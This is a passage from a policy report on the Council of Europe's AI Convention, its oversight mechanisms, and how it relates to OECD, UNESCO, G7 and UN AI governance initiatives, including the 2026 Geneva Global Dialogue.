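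If a bank in Norway and a bank in Ukraine used the same system to refuse loans, the Convention would therefore require different things of the two governments. Norway would have to ensure that rejected customers benefit from the treaty's rules on records, information and complaints where the refusal significantly affects their human rights. Ukraine could choose other measures. Its declaration seems to be enough for now, because Article 3 requires a Party to name one of the two options and does not clearly require a list of measures. Ukraine would have to give details in its first report as a Party.

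The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, which pushed for the choice, have not yet declared which option they will take. They do not have to do so until they ratify. The drafters expected governments that take the lighter option to do more as their regulation of the private sector develops, but the treaty sets no date for this.

### Who checks compliance

The Convention relies mainly on reports and national bodies for oversight. Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and deals with private companies. The Conference will decide the format of these reports and can also recommend how to interpret the treaty. Its recommendations are not binding, but Parties should take them into account in good faith.

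Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial body to oversee compliance, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. None of the voluntary systems can impose this duty. A Party may use an existing body, such as a data protection authority. The Explanatory Report even allows oversight functions within government departments, provided they have enough distance from the people they supervise.

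The Convention has no court of its own, no procedure for individuals to complain to an international body, and no fines or other penalties. If two Parties disagree about what it requires, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or use other peaceful means of their choice, and the Conference can only advise them.

The voluntary texts have their own ways of following up:

| Text | Who provides information | What happens to it | Is there a legal duty to report? |
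|---|---|---|---|
| The Convention | Parties, within two years and then periodically | The Conference of the Parties discusses it and may make recommendations | Yes, once in force |
| OECD AI Principles | Governments | The OECD monitors progress and publishes a database of policies | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Member states, some of which also volunteer for a readiness assessment | In a readiness assessment, UNESCO helps to examine a country's laws, institutions and skills | Yes, under UNESCO's constitution; readiness assessments are voluntary |
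| Hiroshima code | AI developers that volunteer | The OECD publishes their answers to a common set of questions | No |

Like the Convention, UNESCO's Recommendation has a legal duty to report behind it. The Recommendation is not binding, but UNESCO's constitution obliges member states to report on what they have done about the organisation's recommendations. The Convention has not yet produced any reports, while the other three systems are already running. According to GPPi, the OECD's database held more than 1,300 national and international AI policies by 2025, most of them non-binding. The Hiroshima reports contain information from the developers themselves, which the Convention's reports may lack because a government that reports on its laws need not describe how any particular company tests its models.

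HUDERIA, the voluntary risk assessment method, is already in use too. The Council of Europe tested it with members and observer states, and a training course in June 2025 drew 100 participants from 30 countries. Governments that haven't signed the Convention can also use HUDERIA, and it could make national risk assessments more alike.

### Critics and the drafters' reply

Civil society groups warned of most of these weaknesses during the negotiations. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and ECNL (the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law) said the treaty could end up as a declaration of principles with little binding force. They wanted bans on unacceptable uses, independent oversight and the same duties for private companies as for governments. They also objected to the exclusion of national security. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the finished draft but also regretted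 that it did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, an article by CAIDP, a policy group that works on AI and democracy.

The drafters replied that a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the committee during the negotiations, argued that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", with room for governments to adapt obligations to their own legal systems. Supporters also point to the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which is still relevant more than two decades after its adoption and has spread well beyond Europe.

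So far this strategy has brought signatures but no ratifications from the four governments that wanted the lighter rules for companies. Hoxtell considers US ratification under the Trump administration highly unlikely. If the United States never ratifies, the drafters will have weakened the rules on companies for every Party partly to win over a country that didn't join. The concession could still prove worthwhile if Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom ratify.

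The reporting system involves the same trade-off. The Conference could ask for detailed reports to make it easier to see which governments are doing little, but Hoxtell warns that such scrutiny could deter countries that have yet to ratify. The first Parties will write the reporting rules and so set the standard.

Tightening the treaty later would be difficult. Under Article 28, an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it, so each new Party adds another government that can block stricter rules. The preamble leaves open the option of supplementing the Convention with further instruments on specific issues. Governments that want stronger duties for private companies could agree on them in a separate protocol, without changing the Convention for the others.

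## How the organisations coordinate and where they compete

While ratification of the Convention is pending, the other organisations continue to produce their own texts and tools. No single body has authority over all of them. Most coordination is informal and depends on governments and officials who work in several organisations at once.

### Shared meetings and overlapping memberships

According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, the OECD, UNESCO and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe sent representatives to the negotiations on the Convention. UN bodies had already taken part in CAHAI, the committee that examined whether a treaty was feasible. None of these organisations could vote. Their participation mainly contributed wording, above all the OECD's definition of an AI system. GPPi found that company representatives also asked for a definition in line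 with the OECD's, so that firms would not face conflicting duties.

Memberships also overlap. Every G7 government has signed the Convention or is covered by the EU's signature, and all seven belong to the OECD. Ideas can therefore spread between the Council of Europe, the OECD and the G7 without any agreement between their secretariats. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, gave an example at a July 2026 UN meeting in Geneva, recorded in the UN's *Thematic discussion 3*. Japan based its domestic guidelines and its AI law on the OECD AI Principles, and the G7 also built the Hiroshima Process on them. Japan has since compared the Hiroshima framework with an advanced-model framework from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and Iida reported some gaps but far more similarities.

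This channel works only while governments take an interest. The Hiroshima reporting framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a G7 digital ministers' meeting. A month later, the G7 leaders met in Évian, France. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process.

### Joint bodies and projects

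The most visible joint project is GlobalPolicy.AI, a website that eight intergovernmental bodies launched in September 2021. They include the Council of Europe, the OECD, UNESCO, the UN, the World Bank and the European Commission. The site directs policymakers to each organisation's work on AI but has no power to settle differences between their texts.

Initiatives can coordinate more closely by merging, as the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD's AI programme did in July 2024. This left governments with one fewer forum to attend, but the Council of Europe and UNESCO kept their separate programmes.

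The organisations also use each other's events to reach a wider audience. In November 2024, the OECD and the African Union held a dialogue on AI in Cairo, where Hanne Juncher, a Council of Europe director, discussed the Convention with the African Union. No African state had taken part in drafting it, so the OECD event was a convenient way for the Council of Europe to reach governments it rarely deals with.

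Offers of cooperation can also protect an organisation's role. When the UN's advisory body on AI was considering which new functions the UN should take on, the OECD (2024) responded with a list of its own work in each area. One proposed function was a regular report on cross-border risks. The OECD wanted any new work to complement the International AI Safety Report and the AI summits. It also pointed out that it had set up an expert group on AI futures for this purpose in 2023, and suggested that a representative of the UN Secretariat could join it. The General Assembly instead created its own scientific panel.

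### HUDERIA and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment

The Council of Europe and UNESCO each offer a voluntary method for assessing an AI system before and during its use. The Council of Europe developed its method, HUDERIA, with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI and data science.

| | HUDERIA | UNESCO's ethical impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | 2023 |
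| Main users | Public bodies and companies | Mainly public officials who buy AI systems |
| What it covers | Risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | UNESCO's ethical principles, including environmental sustainability |
| How it works | Analysis of the context, talks with affected people, assessment of risks and impacts, then a plan to reduce them | Questions about the project and its governance, then questions on each principle |

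The two methods overlap a great deal. Both require the user to describe what the system is for, who could be harmed and what would reduce the harm. HUDERIA has a more structured way of ranking harms, based on how grave they would be, how many people they would affect, whether they could be undone and how likely they are. UNESCO's method includes questions that HUDERIA largely omits, such as those about energy use.

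An assessment done for the Council of Europe does not automatically count for UNESCO, or vice versa, and neither organisation certifies assessments. However, Article 16 of the Convention does not prescribe a method, so a city that had used UNESCO's questions before buying a system to detect welfare fraud could reuse its answers on discrimination, privacy and human oversight. It would probably have to add an analysis of the rule of law, for instance whether claimants could still challenge a decision effectively. The national government would decide whether the result was enough.

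Reusing work across rulebooks is harder than their similar headings suggest. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described in Geneva how the firm had tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of different rulebooks. Several of them included "transparency", but in an ISO standard it meant that a model had to be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. Ahmed concluded that a shared vocabulary is not enough and that somebody has to compare the individual controls.

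A lack of funding may limit HUDERIA's spread more than its content does. The Council of Europe has already helped smaller members apply it, but GPPi found that future funding for training and outreach was uncertain. The Council's budget has been tighter since it expelled Russia.

### What the Convention itself provides for

Article 25 covers international cooperation. It encourages Parties to help states outside the treaty, though according to the Explanatory Report this help need not include money. The exchange of information about risks extends to the private sector.

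The Conference of the Parties could become a more regular link between the organisations. It will be able to seek expert advice and work with outside bodies, and the drafters strongly encouraged Parties to invite signatories that have not yet ratified to share what they are doing. But no article gives the OECD, UNESCO or any UN office a seat or formal role. The Parties could admit them as observers under the rules of procedure, which are due within twelve months of the Convention's entry into force.

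Those rules will also affect how much work governments duplicate. The Conference could let Parties reuse the information they already send to the OECD and UNESCO. If it designs a new format, a small ministry may have to describe the same laws three times.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN is the main alternative venue. Its General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both follow from the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that UN members adopted in 2024.

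The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to *International Organisations and AI*, a guide from the Austrian communications regulator RTR, the panel assesses the evidence on AI each year and is supposed to provide early warning of new developments. It does not negotiate rules. In its first report it declined to recommend policies, because the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

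The Dialogue is a meeting at which governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All 193 UN member states were invited, and the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, although Tanner and colleagues describe the meeting as the first AI forum at which all 193 sat at the same table.

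The meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It did not produce a treaty or a new set of principles. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
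- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives should fit together better.

Two of the four concern development. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Unequal access to computing power helps to explain the governments' choice. The panel's report estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. For a government with very little of the rest, help with obtaining AI may seem more urgent than a treaty on how to use it lawfully.

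Critics doubt that the talks will produce results. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* argues that the UN lacks the authority to turn the Dialogue into action, and that the meeting largely avoided AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The Convention would not cover much of either, given its exemptions for defence and national security.

The Dialogue's future is also less secure than the panel's. The UN describes it as a yearly event, but its current mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel has a three-year term.

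### The Convention in Geneva

The Convention played a small part in Geneva. None of the four areas of agreement mentions it. According to the UN's automatic transcript, Poland's representative welcomed it in the human rights session as the first binding treaty to bring AI within the order of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Uruguay, which has signed the Convention, spoke about gender equality in the same session and did not mention the treaty.

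The EU's silence on the Convention is more surprising, because the EU had ratified it only seven weeks earlier and was still the only one to have done so. The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the statement that the Commission's Roberto Viola delivered for the Union and its members, describes the EU's own AI rules and praises the scientific panel but does not mention the Convention. Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue* reports that, in a different statement, the EU did ask the Dialogue to build on existing work, including that of the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the Hiroshima Process.

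Japan has also signed the Convention. When a moderator asked which existing legal frameworks and policy instruments could serve as building blocks for common rules, Iida named the OECD AI Principles and the Hiroshima Process, both voluntary. The choice probably reflects where Japan has invested its effort more than any objection to the treaty.

The Convention received more attention at the events around the Dialogue. The Council of Europe reported that Matthias Kloth, one of its officials, spoke about the treaty's lessons at a side event whose hosts included the Netherlands, Peru and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. On 8 July Lithuania held a session on what global governance could learn from the treaty, which ITU listed as *Human-Centred Model for Global AI Governance*. On 10 July the Council of Europe held a session on practical tools for officials, such as those in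 a health ministry buying an AI system to prioritise patients.

### Who is left out of the existing initiatives

The UN's main argument for its own role is that most countries have no part in the other initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of its advisory body, published in September 2024, examined seven initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD AI Principles, the G20's AI principles, the drafting of the Convention, and declarations from the Global Partnership on AI, the G7 and the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. The seven G7 members took part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, took part in none.

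The count leaves out UN texts, including UNESCO's Recommendation, which all of UNESCO's members adopted. Many of the 118 countries had therefore agreed to at least one international text on AI. For the Convention, the advisory body counted the countries that took part in the drafting rather than those that signed.

People now use the figure of 118 countries more loosely. In Geneva, the Costa Rican co-chair of a session cited the scientific panel's finding that 118 countries are "not meaningfully engaged" in the main international discussions on AI, although 163 countries had by then sent delegations to the Dialogue. The concern that many countries are left out still applies to the Convention, which most of the world's countries cannot yet join.

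### Can a treaty among like-minded states spread?

Supporters of the Council of Europe's approach argue that governments that broadly agree should write the rules first, and that others will join when they find them useful. They point to the Council's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which a limited group of mostly European states opened for signature in 2001. It now has around 80 Parties, including Brazil, Ghana, Japan, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States.

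Some countries outside Europe have shown interest in the AI Convention. The drafting committee directed its outreach at Latin America and Africa, and Uruguay signed in September 2025. GPPi reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea had expressed interest in becoming observers. But observers take on no duties under the treaty, so their interest is weak evidence that any of them will join.

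Article 31 of the AI Convention lets a single Party keep an applicant out, which sceptics see as an obstacle to wider membership. The Budapest Convention has essentially the same rule and has spread anyway.

The two treaties differ more in what they offer. Parties to the Budapest Convention help each other obtain electronic evidence for criminal cases, so each country that joins gives police in the others another source of help. The AI Convention offers advice, exchanges of information and a vote in the Conference. GPPi suggests that some governments will want that vote to influence the early rules, and that countries without AI laws could use the treaty as an inexpensive starting point. Both are plausible reasons to join, but weaker than access to evidence.

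Another test is how quickly the AI Convention enters into force. The Budapest Convention, which had the same ratification threshold, did so two years and seven months after it opened for signature. To match this, the AI Convention would need four more ratifications by the end of 2026.

The absence of China and India from the negotiations is a more serious objection, and GPPi sees it as a gap in the treaty's legitimacy. China's absence was partly intended. American officials in the Biden administration saw the treaty as a way for democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, and as possibly useful in their rivalry with China. They wanted it to cover national security, partly because this would have made it harder for governments that disrespect human rights to join, but the EU and others refused.

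The cybercrime precedent is less encouraging. China, India and Russia never joined the Budapest Convention, and Russia pressed for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. A successful treaty among like-minded states can therefore coexist with a rival global one.

Mahmoud Javadi, a researcher in Brussels, argued in 2024 that a UN treaty on AI would be harder still to achieve. In Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, the reasoning starts from the Council of Europe's advantages: it worked mainly with like-minded states and often kept civil society out of the room, yet it still had to exempt national security and give governments a choice over private companies. The UN would have to reconcile much more divergent views. Javadi considered three outcomes:

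1. The leading AI powers block a treaty that covers companies.
2. They weaken it to suit themselves, and many states, especially in the Global South, are dissatisfied.
3. The UN adopts a strict treaty that covers companies and national security, but the United States, China and many European countries stay out.

Javadi thought the third outcome the most plausible and compared it to the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the nuclear powers have not joined. Javadi also preferred this outcome, because a binding UN treaty with fewer members could gain more over time.

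So far the UN has done none of these things. It adopted the non-binding Compact and then created a panel and a discussion forum. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the Geneva meeting that the aim was to build bridges between different approaches without merging them into a single model. Javadi was probably right about the difficulty, although the cybercrime treaty shows that UN members can agree on binding rules despite deep political divisions. Human rights groups said that treaty's safeguards were too weak. A UN treaty on AI that China and Russia accepted would probably face the same criticism, which is a good reason to keep a separate treaty for governments willing to accept stronger duties.

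### The United States and China

The United States is still a signatory of the Convention but is unlikely to ratify it under President Trump. It will also leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026, a withdrawal the State Department announced in July 2025.

The United States takes a similar position on the UN's AI work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to gain central control over AI. It still took part in the Geneva Dialogue at working level, where Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

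The United States prefers coalitions that it leads. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues. The countries issued the statement at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica has a non-binding declaration with 24 signatories, including the EU.

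In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, more than have signed the Convention. The signing came less than a year after President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Chinese officials present the organisation as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and it would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.
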